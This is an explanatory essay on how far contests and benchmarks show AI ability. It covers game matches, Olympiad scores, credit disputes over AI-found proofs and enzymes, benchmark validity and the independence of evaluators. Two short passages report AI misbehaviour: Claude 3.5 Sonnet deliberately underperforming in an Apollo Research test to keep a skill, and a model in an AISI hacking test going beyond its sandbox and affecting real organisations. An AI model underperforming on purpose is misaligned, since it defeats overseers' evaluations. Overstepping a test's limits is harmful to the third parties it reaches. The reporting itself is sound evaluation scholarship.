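People and programs differ in how they see a video game and how quickly they can act in it. OpenAI and DeepMind each claimed to have built a program that could match or beat professional players, and critics of both claims objected mainly to the conditions of the matches. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five control characters called heroes. DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map.

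| Term of the contest | Criticism | Later change |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Five: both teams used the same five heroes | This left out most of the game, including the choice of heroes | 18 heroes in August 2018 and 17 in the 2019 match, out of more than 100 |
| OpenAI Five: five couriers that nobody could kill | A constant supply of healing items favoured its aggressive style | One ordinary courier from late August 2018 |
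| OpenAI Five: reactions in 80 milliseconds | No person reacts that fast | 200 milliseconds from August 2018 |
| OpenAI Five: the game's data arrived directly as numbers | It knew every visible distance and health total at once | None |
| AlphaStar: it saw all visible parts of the map together | A person has to move a camera around | A camera view from January 2019 |
| AlphaStar: no strict limit on short bursts of actions | It could control many units with inhuman precision | At most 22 distinct actions in five seconds |
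| AlphaStar: one race and one map | This covered only a small part of the game | All three races, on the maps of the public league |

In early August 2018 OpenAI Five won two games out of three against a team of commentators and former professionals, losing the third, for which the audience picked its heroes. Later that month it lost both its games at The International, the Dota 2 world championship. It no longer had the special couriers, but it also faced better players and did not choose its own heroes, so the losses can't show how much the couriers had helped.

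The best answer to the critics came in April 2019, when OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. OpenAI then let the public play it for a few days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. Among its 42 defeats were some by teams that found ways to beat it that two games against OG could not have revealed. OpenAI retired the system without lifting the limit on heroes. Its claim to have beaten the world champions is sound for a version of Dota 2 with 17 heroes, but nobody knows how the system would have done in the full game.

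AlphaStar beat two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, 5–0 each in December 2018. DeepMind pointed out that it averaged about 280 actions a minute, fewer than either opponent. Players replied that the average was misleading because professionals make many redundant clicks, while AlphaStar concentrated its actions in battles, where it briefly exceeded 1,000 a minute and hardly wasted any. DeepMind also used a different version of the program in each game, so neither man could learn from his defeats.

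In January 2019 Komincz beat a version that had to use a camera. That version had trained for only about a week, so this single loss is weak evidence about the camera's effect. The final version, which DeepMind described that October, addressed both main complaints. It played anonymously in the public league, under camera and action limits, and ranked above 99.8% of active players with each race. That supports DeepMind's claim at the time that it had reached grandmaster level. But DeepMind did not repeat the two earlier 5–0 matches under the new limits.

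### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students six problems worth seven points each, over two sessions of four and a half hours. On 19 July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of that year's problems, scoring 35 of 42 points. The model had worked within the students' time limit, without tools or the internet, and had written its proofs in ordinary language. Two days later Google DeepMind announced the same score for a version of its Gemini model.

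OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark its proofs, and all three had to agree. The IMO's own coordinators marked DeepMind's proofs by the official marking scheme, which is not public. The difference mattered because the threshold for a gold medal was 35 points, and Thang Luong of DeepMind remarked that losing a single point would have turned OpenAI's gold into silver. OpenAI published its proofs so that others could mark them, a check that DeepMind didn't need. Mathematicians who read the proofs generally accepted them, so OpenAI's score is probably right.

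The two companies also quarrelled over when to announce their results, though this does not affect the scores. Joseph Myers, a coordinator, reported that the IMO had asked AI companies to wait until a week after the closing ceremony, to avoid overshadowing the students. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that an organiser had asked it to wait only until the ceremony was over, and that it had done so. OpenAI had not joined the IMO's arrangement for testing models, so it may never have received the longer request. DeepMind also announced within the week, with the organisers' permission.

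Official marking could not show whether an AI system had worked without human help. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, cautioned that the organisers could not verify how much computing power the companies had used or whether people had been involved. DeepMind disclosed that it had given Gemini a collection of good solutions to other problems and general hints on how to approach Olympiad questions. The mathematician Terence Tao declined to compare such results, noting that students would also score higher if they had several days, if their team leader rewrote the questions, or if the team worked together and submitted only its best answers.

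Some of these differences had affected the previous year's claim. In 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three Olympiad problems, but people first translated the problems into formal language by hand, and one solution took about three days. DeepMind said so at the time, but a peer-reviewed journal did not publish the methods until more than a year later, according to Scientific American's *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use*.

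### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the equations can break down. It shows that a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. A proof checker has confirmed every step, and the only disputes are over credit and the origin of the method.

According to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University had announced a related result with Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, about 12 hours earlier. They had shown that the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity, also break down under a smooth force. Both men used AI systems heavily and built on earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa.

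OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account of how people and agents divided the work:

1. On 1 September OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all those still open.
2. They gave separate groups of agents different versions of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some groups had to prove that the fluid always stays smooth and others that it can break down.
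3. Nearly 100 agents solved an easier problem, the Euler equations without an outside force, in about 50 hours.
4. The researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution.
5. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.
6. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start.

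People therefore chose the problem, assigned the agents, and decided which results to pass on. The proof checker judged the final output. Before the announcement, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck told Alpöge that the model needed "very little human input". Buckmaster says this proved untrue. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* reports that Bubeck has since said nobody on the team had research-level expertise in fluid dynamics, so they could not have contributed much mathematics. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the team seems to have managed the search closely while leaving the mathematics to the agents. That is more help than a WCCC operator could give but much less than a co-author gives.

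Buckmaster's more serious concern is the method. He considers using an outside force an unusual route that almost nobody else he knew of was pursuing, and he believes that news of the pair's progress reached OpenAI before its effort began. The pair had also put their drafts into Codex throughout the project. He stresses that he does not know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the pair's, while its Euler proof used a totally different one.

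OpenAI replies that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It recognises their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force. In its first account, OpenAI said it thought it unlikely, but could not rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes a stronger statement, in which OpenAI called it "impossible" for Buckmaster's Codex prompts of the last two months to have influenced the system. Buckmaster dates the pair's main breakthrough to mid-August, within those two months, so the stronger denial would cover the drafts that matter most if OpenAI can document it.

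The similarity between the methods is weak evidence of a leak. The official statement of the problem includes versions with an outside force, and OpenAI assigned some agents to them. Those agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach. Two groups that start from the same papers may well arrive at similar proofs. A peculiar intermediate step shared only with the pair's unpublished drafts would be much better evidence, like the obsolete Crafty code in Rybka.

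The two sides also disagree about what OpenAI offered. Buckmaster says Bubeck twice asked for Alpöge to be removed as an author. Bubeck denies asking to remove him from his own work. He says he was discussing who might rewrite OpenAI's proof, and thought it inappropriate for an Anthropic employee to be an author of the rewrite. The conversations were private, and no independent body has examined either account.

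### Anthropic's enzymes

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Nobody knows yet what the system does. A long row of repeated DNA units sits next to the enzyme's gene, an arrangement that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery, "with only high-level direction from our scientists."

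Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's finding was essentially the same as his team's unpublished work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that his team had been studying the enzymes for four years and had shared some of that work with Claude. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which carries a New York Times report, Anthropic answered that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. Rodríguez Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that he thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

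A mathematical proof is valid whoever suggested the idea, but Anthropic's claim is largely about who noticed the odd repeats in the DNA. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by its researchers Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how people and AI agents divided the work. People chose to search reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Agents then surveyed these enzymes across 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins. The researchers write that session transcripts show Claude read the DNA directly and recognised the repeats.

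That choice of enzyme family was substantial guidance, since it ruled out most of the database before the agents began. They still had a great deal to search, and noticing an unexpected pattern is a real contribution even in a narrow field. But how much they contributed depends on whether anyone told them to look for repeats, and "high-level direction" is too vague to settle this. For comparison, when Anthropic had Claude design proteins, it supplied a prompt of roughly 16,000 words, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. An agent may do a long task alone after receiving instructions that long, but its result depends partly on those instructions.

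Whether Mestre found the repeats first is a separate question from whether Claude could find them. If an agent flagged the repeats before any person mentioned them, and had not learned of them in training, the claim that it noticed them is true even if the Copenhagen team saw them years earlier.

### Prompts, logs and prior contacts

Mathematicians have begun to ask for the records that would answer such questions. In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) argued that anyone who obtains a proof with AI agents should explain how, much as an experimental scientist describes the apparatus. One reader objected that nobody asks human mathematicians to document where their ideas came from, and that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most research. Woit answered that mathematicians need to know what the new tools can do and how people are using them, and that reproducibility was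 not his point. His answer is convincing for a capability claim, because the proof alone doesn't show what the AI did and what people did.

AGMAI, an advisory group of mathematicians, received more than 600 survey replies before making its recommendations. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) asks companies to publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of the model's reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost. It also asks them to explain how they came to use AI on that problem and, when they release many results together, to report how many comparable problems the models failed to solve. For papers by individual researchers, Kretschmer's *On AI Disclosures* (2026) calls for journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure.

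Each kind of record would settle a different part of the two disputes:

| Record | Navier–Stokes | Enzymes |
|---|---|---|
| Dated prompts | Whether a person suggested an outside force, or particular papers, beyond the official wording | Whether a person told the agents to look for repeats |
| Full agent logs | Where the method first appeared and what the agents had read | Whether an agent noticed the repeats unprompted, and who picked them for further study |
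| Record of prior contacts | What OpenAI's staff knew about the pair's work, and when | Whether the biology team knew of the Copenhagen research |
| Training data records | Whether the pair's drafts, or data derived from them, reached the model | Whether the Copenhagen team's conversations did |

OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts. That would be a good start, but the prompts can't show what the agents read. The full logs could, but the agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving Navier–Stokes. Reading one a minute around the clock would take a person more than five years, so an auditor would have to search the logs for the first mention of each key idea. A summary would be shorter, but OpenAI would decide what to leave out.

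The timing of the rumours shows why contacts need a separate record. OpenAI dates the rumours to 1 September, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said they were on the internet. Woit could find no public version earlier than 4 September. He may have missed an earlier post, or the news may have reached OpenAI privately. Messages from those days would show which happened, and whether they included the method or only the news that somebody had solved a famous problem.

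Logs of the agents' work begin too late to show whether a scientist's prior knowledge influenced the choice of what to search. If a biologist had heard about the Copenhagen team's enzymes at a conference and proposed searching that family without giving another reason, the agents' transcripts would look the same. There is no public evidence that this happened at Anthropic. Ruling it out would require dated notes on how its scientists chose reverse transcriptases, and a statement from each of them about what they had already heard.

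## What a contest result says about wider ability

Full logs could show what OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents did on one problem each, but not how well the same agents would do on others. To infer wider ability, a reader also needs the third premise set out at the start, that the test measures the ability named. The comparison with chess is weakest here. Chess has fixed rules, an undisputed winner and a single skill. Claims about frontier models often concern open-ended work, such as research, where experts disagree about what a good result looks like, so a test could follow every TCEC rule and still not measure the ability claimed.

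Stockfish can beat any human at chess and can do nothing else, so winning at chess can't by itself be evidence of general intelligence. But a language model that plays chess also writes, translates and programs, and how well it plays might indicate how well it does those things.

### Validity and reliability

A test is reliable if repeating it gives much the same result. It has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. A 10,000-game match between two engines would reliably show which plays better chess, but it would not show which explains its moves better to a beginner. Extra games and game pairs make a result more reliable but not more valid.

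*Measuring what Matters* (2025) lists several kinds of evidence that a test is valid, including whether its tasks cover all the important aspects of the ability, and whether its scores agree with those on other tests of the same ability and agree less with those on tests of different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) uses mathematics as its example. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, their scores should rise and fall together from model to model. If they agreed just as closely with scores on a reading test, there would be little reason to think they measured mathematics in particular.

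The most useful evidence for a buyer shows whether the score predicts results in actual use. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives an example where it did not. A tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, did well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53% came with any evidence that they measure what they are meant to measure (construct validity). Only 16% reported a margin of error or a statistical test when comparing models, and many were therefore also weak on reliability.

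### Kaggle's Game Arena

In August 2025 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a Google-owned site for data science contests, launched Game Arena, where language models play games against each other. Google's own Gemini models compete, a conflict of interest discussed in the next section. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* called games "a robust signal of their general problem-solving intelligence" and said they require thinking similar to that needed in science and business.

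The first event was a chess knockout between eight models. OpenAI's o3 won every match 4–0, including the final against Grok, according to Chessdom's *o3 OpenAI wins Kaggle Game Arena AI Exhibition Chess*. In February 2026 the organisers added poker and Werewolf, a game of deception, and broadcast three days of matches. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, explained that chess tests reasoning and planning, poker tests how models handle risk, and Werewolf tests "soft skills" such as negotiation.

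Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Game Arena*, published the rules and full results that September, for models available in February:

- **Chess.** Each pair of models plays 40 games, half with each colour. (Google had promised over a hundred.) The model receives the position and the earlier moves as text, without a list of legal moves. If it fails four times on the same turn to give a legal move, it loses.
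- **Poker.** Each pair plays 20,000 hands of two-player Texas hold'em. The organisers deal every sequence of 100 hands twice, and the players swap seats and cards the second time. Much of the luck of the deal then cancels out, as an opening's bias does in a game pair.
- **Werewolf.** Eight players debate in ordinary language. Two are secretly werewolves, and the other six try to identify them and vote them out. Under the usual rules the villagers won 73% of trial games, so the organisers changed the rules until that fell to 57%. Gemini 3 Pro played every role in these trials, which may have suited the rules to its style.

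| Model | Chess rating | Poker, big blinds won per 100 hands | Place in Werewolf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1325 | −15.2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1297 | 5.5 | 2 |
| o3 | 1009 | 29.7 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 46.6 | 3 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 27.1 | 7 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 632 | −19.2 | 6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 525 | −94.9 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 236 | 17.6 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 189 | 12.8 | 5 |
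| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 122 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 | −10.1 | – |

The chess scale starts at zero for the weakest model, so these ratings can't be compared with human ratings. The gaps between models still have their usual meaning. Gemini 3 Pro is rated 316 points above o3, the previous summer's winner, and would be expected to score 86% against it.

The two Gemini models led the chess and Werewolf rankings, but Gemini 3 Pro lost to the field overall in poker. Bad luck can't explain the loss, because its 95% interval runs from −19 to −11. The poker result conflicts with The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, which reported in February that the two models led all the rankings.

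### Does winning at one game predict anything else?

A rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With n models, and d as the difference between a model's places in the two rankings, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Game Arena also ran the chess contest from 20 popular openings. The top two of the 11 models swapped places and the rest kept theirs, so Spearman's ρ between the two chess rankings is 0.99. The chess ranking is therefore very reliable. Ten of the models also played poker. The squared differences between their places in chess and poker add up to 138, so ρ is 1 − 828/990, or 0.16. The chess and Werewolf rankings agree better, at 0.62 over eight models, while the poker and Werewolf rankings hardly agree, at 0.21.

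Ten models are too few to estimate the true correlation between chess and poker results precisely, and it could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.7. But a strong chess result did not guarantee a good poker result. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues write that strength is "not consistent across games", and present this as a reason to add more games. A more varied set would cover more abilities, but their finding also means that a chess win is mainly evidence of chess ability, which is hard to reconcile with Google's earlier claim about general intelligence.

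Scores on ordinary benchmarks correlate much more strongly with each other, so a good score on one does predict good scores on others. Zhu compared 96 model configurations on 12 non-game benchmarks and found an average rank correlation of 0.79. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, even though the tests ranged from academic knowledge to simulated professional work.

Part of that agreement arises because newer models tend to be better at everything. Release date alone accounted for about half the variation in the main factor behind Zhu's scores. The models in Game Arena all came out within about eight months of each other, so this shared progress contributes less to any correlation between their results. A benchmark that reliably separates this year's models from last year's may still be poor at showing which of this year's leaders will do better at another task, which is what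 buyers usually need to know.

Zhu also tested whether the four benchmarks of professional and agentic work measure a separate ability. Zhu looked for a cluster of scores that rose and fell together, separately from the rest, and found none. Zhu also predicted the scores on each of these benchmarks from the remaining eleven. The predictions were slightly better when they assumed three underlying abilities instead of one, but only under some statistical models. A single overall score is therefore a decent summary, though it loses some information.

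Studies that compare games with other benchmarks are small. *LLM CHESS* (2025) found a correlation of 0.69 between chess ratings and scores on a programming benchmark. The reported p-value of 0.089 implies that the comparison used seven models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from slightly negative to 0.95. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) compared several video games with 20 benchmarks, using eight models. Scores on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, correlated strongly with scores in mathematics and programming. A real link is plausible, since all three reward planning several steps ahead. But with 20 benchmarks, about one would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance even if the game were unrelated to all of them.

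Any such correlation can also disappear if a company tunes its model to the game. Training on millions of chess games would raise a model's rating in Game Arena without making it better at programming.

### Why a failure proves less than a success

One valid demonstration is enough to show that a system can do something, but showing that it can't would require ruling out every prompt, scaffold and budget that might have worked. A bad score therefore shows only that this attempt failed, while a good score shows that the system has the ability under the conditions of the test, provided that nobody leaked the answers or helped it.

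Chess has the same asymmetry. Stockfish's 28 losses to AlphaZero in 2017 showed only how it played with poor settings. Language models have more settings that can be poorly chosen. *General Modular Harness for LLM Agents in Multi-Turn Gaming Environments* (2025) found that automatically improving the prompts raised models' average game scores and made the scores vary less.

The poker result may be partly of this kind. Gemini 3 Pro folded its big blind 44% of the time when the opponent raised first, more often than any other model, and it re-raised only 6% of the time. Playing too cautiously loses money in two-player poker. The organisers had told every model to maximise its expected winnings, because a model might otherwise play to protect its bankroll. An added instruction about folding might have turned Gemini's loss into a profit. If so, Gemini had the skill to win but didn't use it by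 default, and a user who didn't give it that instruction would still lose money.

The ranking of models can also change with the set-up. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gave models an hour to write a program that plays the video game StarCraft. When all the models used the same scaffold, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 tied for first. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (2026), each model used its own company's scaffold, most at a higher reasoning setting. Astra led clearly, and Opus 5.5 shared third place with two others. The scoring and the set of competing models had also changed, so the scaffold may not be the cause of the change in ranking.

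The best predictor of a model's score in the second version was how much it practised against strong opponents during the hour. Astra's program won only 7% of its games against the three best human-written programs, but that is no evidence of what Astra could write in a week.

A language model can also fail on purpose. In 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave wrong answers to arithmetic questions after reading that a high score would lead its developers to remove the skill. A chess engine can't tell a tournament from a test at home unless its author programs it to. An evaluator of a frontier model has to consider whether the model recognised the test and had a reason to do badly.

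Negative results still have some value. They are more convincing if the developer chose the settings, as engine authors do, and if the system failed with several scaffolds and without using up its budget.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

A task is verifiable if software can check whether the system succeeded. Developers can train models on such tasks by rewarding each success automatically, which is much harder when success is a matter of judgement. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, contests that software can score, which are the easiest to run, also most overstate what AI can do on other tasks.

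Their main evidence is a study they took part in, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and internet access to write a paper good enough for a leading conference. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results. They gave one paper two out of six and the other one out of six, both clear rejections.

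The agents did all the engineering without help. They proposed research directions close to those the human authors had taken, then abandoned them after trials on small or artificial datasets. Both agents finished with more than half of the money unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found, and the agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

Two papers are a small sample. An agent that produced an acceptable paper half the time would fail twice in a row one time in four. The low grades are stronger evidence than the number of failures, because neither paper came close to being acceptable. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, the researchers acknowledge that they are known for a particular position in this debate, and say they recruited collaborators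 who did not all share it.

One reader of the newsletter objected that the study had tested a model and a scaffold together, so the scaffold might have caused the failures. The researchers had repeated the experiment on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own scaffold, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that the failures came from one unlucky pairing of model and scaffold, but because both changed at once, the result can't show how much a better scaffold would help.

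The evaluation group METR found something similar when it asked models to design new tests of AI. Its researchers judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Meanwhile, the length of the verifiable tasks that models could complete had been doubling about every four months.

These results are good evidence of a gap in 2026, at least for the models tested, but weaker evidence that the gap is growing. Accept-or-reject grading can hide progress, because a paper that improves from one point to three is still rejected. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their study with newer models, and the change in grades will be better evidence of the trend than the first grades were.

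The distinction is also unclear in some cases. OpenAI's agents had to devise their own approach to the Navier–Stokes proof, which is open-ended work by most standards, but a proof checker could verify the finished proof. AI may do well at creative tasks whose results can be checked before it can judge whether a research question is worth asking.

### How well expert judging holds up

Arenas can also include tasks that software cannot check. An organiser can have experts grade anonymous entries and publish how often the experts agree. At the Mathematical Olympiad, experts mark proofs by a detailed scheme, but they know which country each proof comes from. Arena's visitors judge anonymous answers but need no expertise. The Remote Labor Index has people judge finished freelance projects, as a later section describes.

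Experts often disagree about research papers. In 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a rerun.

It helps to compare these figures with chance. If two committees each accepted a random quarter of the papers, they would agree on 62.5% of them, and each would reject three-quarters of the papers that the other accepted. A common measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, subtracts the part due to chance:

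κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

With 75% observed agreement, κ is 0.125/0.375, or about 0.33, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The committees agreed more often than they would have by chance, but one committee's acceptance of an AI-written paper would be only modest evidence of good research. The evidence is even weaker if acceptances are reported selectively, since a developer can submit many papers and announce only those accepted.

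More judges can reduce the noise. The 2014 experiment found that about half of the variation in reviewers' scores was subjective, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.5 for one reviewer. If k reviewers judge independently, the reliability of their average is

k × 0.5/(1 + (k − 1) × 0.5)

Three reviewers would reach a reliability of 0.75 and nine would reach 0.9. But adding reviewers improves only reliability. If all nine favour fashionable topics or long papers, their scores will agree and still measure the wrong thing.

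AI judges would be cheaper, but so far they seem worse at separating good papers from bad ones. In *How Far Are We From True Auto Research?*, human reviewers scored accepted papers 1.52 points higher on average than rejected ones, while an AI reviewer scored them only 0.25 points higher. The comparison favors the human reviewers, because conferences accept papers largely based on those same scores. A fairer test would compare the AI reviewer with a second group of people who had not seen the papers before. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study received useful criticism, which suggests that AI reviewers may be better at finding faults than at ranking papers.

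It is hard to find graders who are expert in a question and don't know who wrote each paper. Researchers with an unpublished paper on the question know it better than anyone, but they will recognise which paper isn't theirs. Outside experts can grade blind if the organiser mixes the agents' papers with papers by people on the same question. They may still recognise AI writing by its style. The organiser can ask them to guess, after grading each paper, whether an AI or a person wrote it, and check whether the papers they took for AI work got lower grades than equally good ones they took for human work.

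## Who runs the test, who pays and what they may see

An organiser can hide every author's name from the graders and still have a reason to want one entrant to win. People tend to call a test independent if someone other than the developer ran it. But running a test is only one of five jobs that can bias the result:

1. Choosing the test, including its questions and scoring rule
2. Operating it
3. Paying for it
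4. Holding the answers, or the evidence that would settle the claim
5. Deciding what to publish

A company might pay for a benchmark without seeing the answers, or it might let outsiders run any test they like but then block their report. The table shows whether each job is outside the entrants' control.

| Body | Chooses | Operates | Pays | Holds answers | Publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCEC | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
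| Chess.com's championship | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| CASP, a protein-structure contest | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arena | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Epoch AI's FrontierMath | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| METR, testing released models | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Yes |
| METR, reviewing Anthropic's risk report in October 2026 | Partly | Partly | Mostly | No | No |
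| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |

TCEC is the most independent, with volunteer staff and sponsored hardware. Chess.com is the least independent because it owns Torch, an engine that plays in its championship. The conflict has done little visible harm, since Torch has usually finished behind Stockfish. A conflict of interest also matters less when outsiders can repeat the test, and here the games are public, so anyone who suspects bias can replay the match-up at home.

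Arena loses marks because it is now a company that sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, and it lets developers withdraw their private variants. Epoch AI loses marks because OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of the answers.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents and assesses their risks, appears twice because its independence depends on the arrangement as well as the organisation. METR gets its money from donations and a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from frontier companies' employees, but it uses "significant free tokens" that the companies provide. One of its donors is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, so agreement between the two is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected organisations.

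AISI is publicly funded and uses its own tests. It gets a "partly" for publication because it tests unreleased models under voluntary agreements with their developers and withholds some details for security. It has published findings that embarrassed both a developer and itself. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5, during a test of hacking skill, had gone beyond the simulated network it was supposed to attack. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model's actions affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, a standard practice it has since ended.

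### CASP and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and finding that shape in a laboratory can take years. In 2020 DeepMind claimed that its program AlphaFold 2 could predict the shape from the sequence of amino acids alone. This claim was at least as surprising as the one about AlphaZero, and specialists accepted it almost at once.

Since 1994 a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) has tested such programs every two years. Laboratories tell the organisers about proteins whose shapes they have worked out, or soon will, but have not yet published. Teams get only the sequences and have a few weeks to send in their predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the laboratory results, without knowing which team sent which prediction. The main score is

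GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈)/4

where P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that the prediction places within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two, and so on. A prediction with 70%, 88%, 96% and 100% at the four distances scores 88.5. The organisers regarded a score of around 90 as comparable to a laboratory result.

AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. Its median on the hardest group of proteins was 87, compared with just under 60 for the best team in 2018 and about 40 in 2016. When CASP announced the results on 30 November 2020, its co-founder John Moult told *Nature* that "in some sense the problem is solved."

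Most of the objections to the AlphaZero match did not apply here. DeepMind had not set up its rivals' programs, so nobody could accuse it of weakening them. It could not have trained on the answers, which were unpublished, and it did not mark its own work. The test was also 25 years old, so people knew how hard it was to gain ten points.

*Science* reported at the time that the organisers still wondered whether DeepMind was cheating. Andrei Lupas, one of the assessors, therefore set an extra protein whose structure nobody knew, so the answer could not have leaked. His own laboratory had failed to solve it in ten years. AlphaFold 2's prediction let his group make sense of its old X-ray data within half an hour.

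CASP is less strict about how programs are operated. Each team runs its own program on whatever hardware it has, much as at the WCCC, and people may help the program. DeepMind entered as a human team and intervened by hand on some proteins. Its researchers later wrote that an improved version did equally well without intervention, but the blind test had covered the program and its team together.

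Hardly anyone doubted the scores, but some scientists objected to the word "solved", because predicting a protein's final shape does not explain how it folds or moves. Others wanted to see the method, which DeepMind published with its code in July 2021.

### How much an evaluator can see

CASP's assessors needed nothing from DeepMind except its predictions. An auditor looking for contamination or unpublished runs needs far more.

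The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with European law, requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. It does not specify what that means in practice. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels, which they match to three phrases in the Code:

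| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Phrase in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: send requests and read the outputs | Minimal | "best practice" | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | "the state of the art" | A large gain in capability |
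| AL3 | White-box: see all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | "more innovative" processes | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

The matching is the researchers' own reading of the Code, and they expect the standards to change. They wrote mainly about dangerous capabilities, where the serious error is to miss something the model can do. Grey-box access helps because it shows the evaluator probabilities, which carry more information than a single answer, so the evaluator's estimate varies less from run to run. With white-box access, the evaluator can retrain the model to see whether it had an ability all along.

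Access also depends on time. Evaluators may get none before a release, or more than 20 working days. Charnock and colleagues note that AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week may be enough to run a finished benchmark, but it leaves little time to find out why a model failed and try again.

A single level can hide an arrangement that is generous in some ways and restrictive in others. Someone checking whether a score was contaminated would learn more from a searchable copy of the training data than from the model's weights, while someone looking for hidden abilities might prefer the weights. Evaluators could avoid this by reporting access, information and time separately.

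### Four levels of assurance

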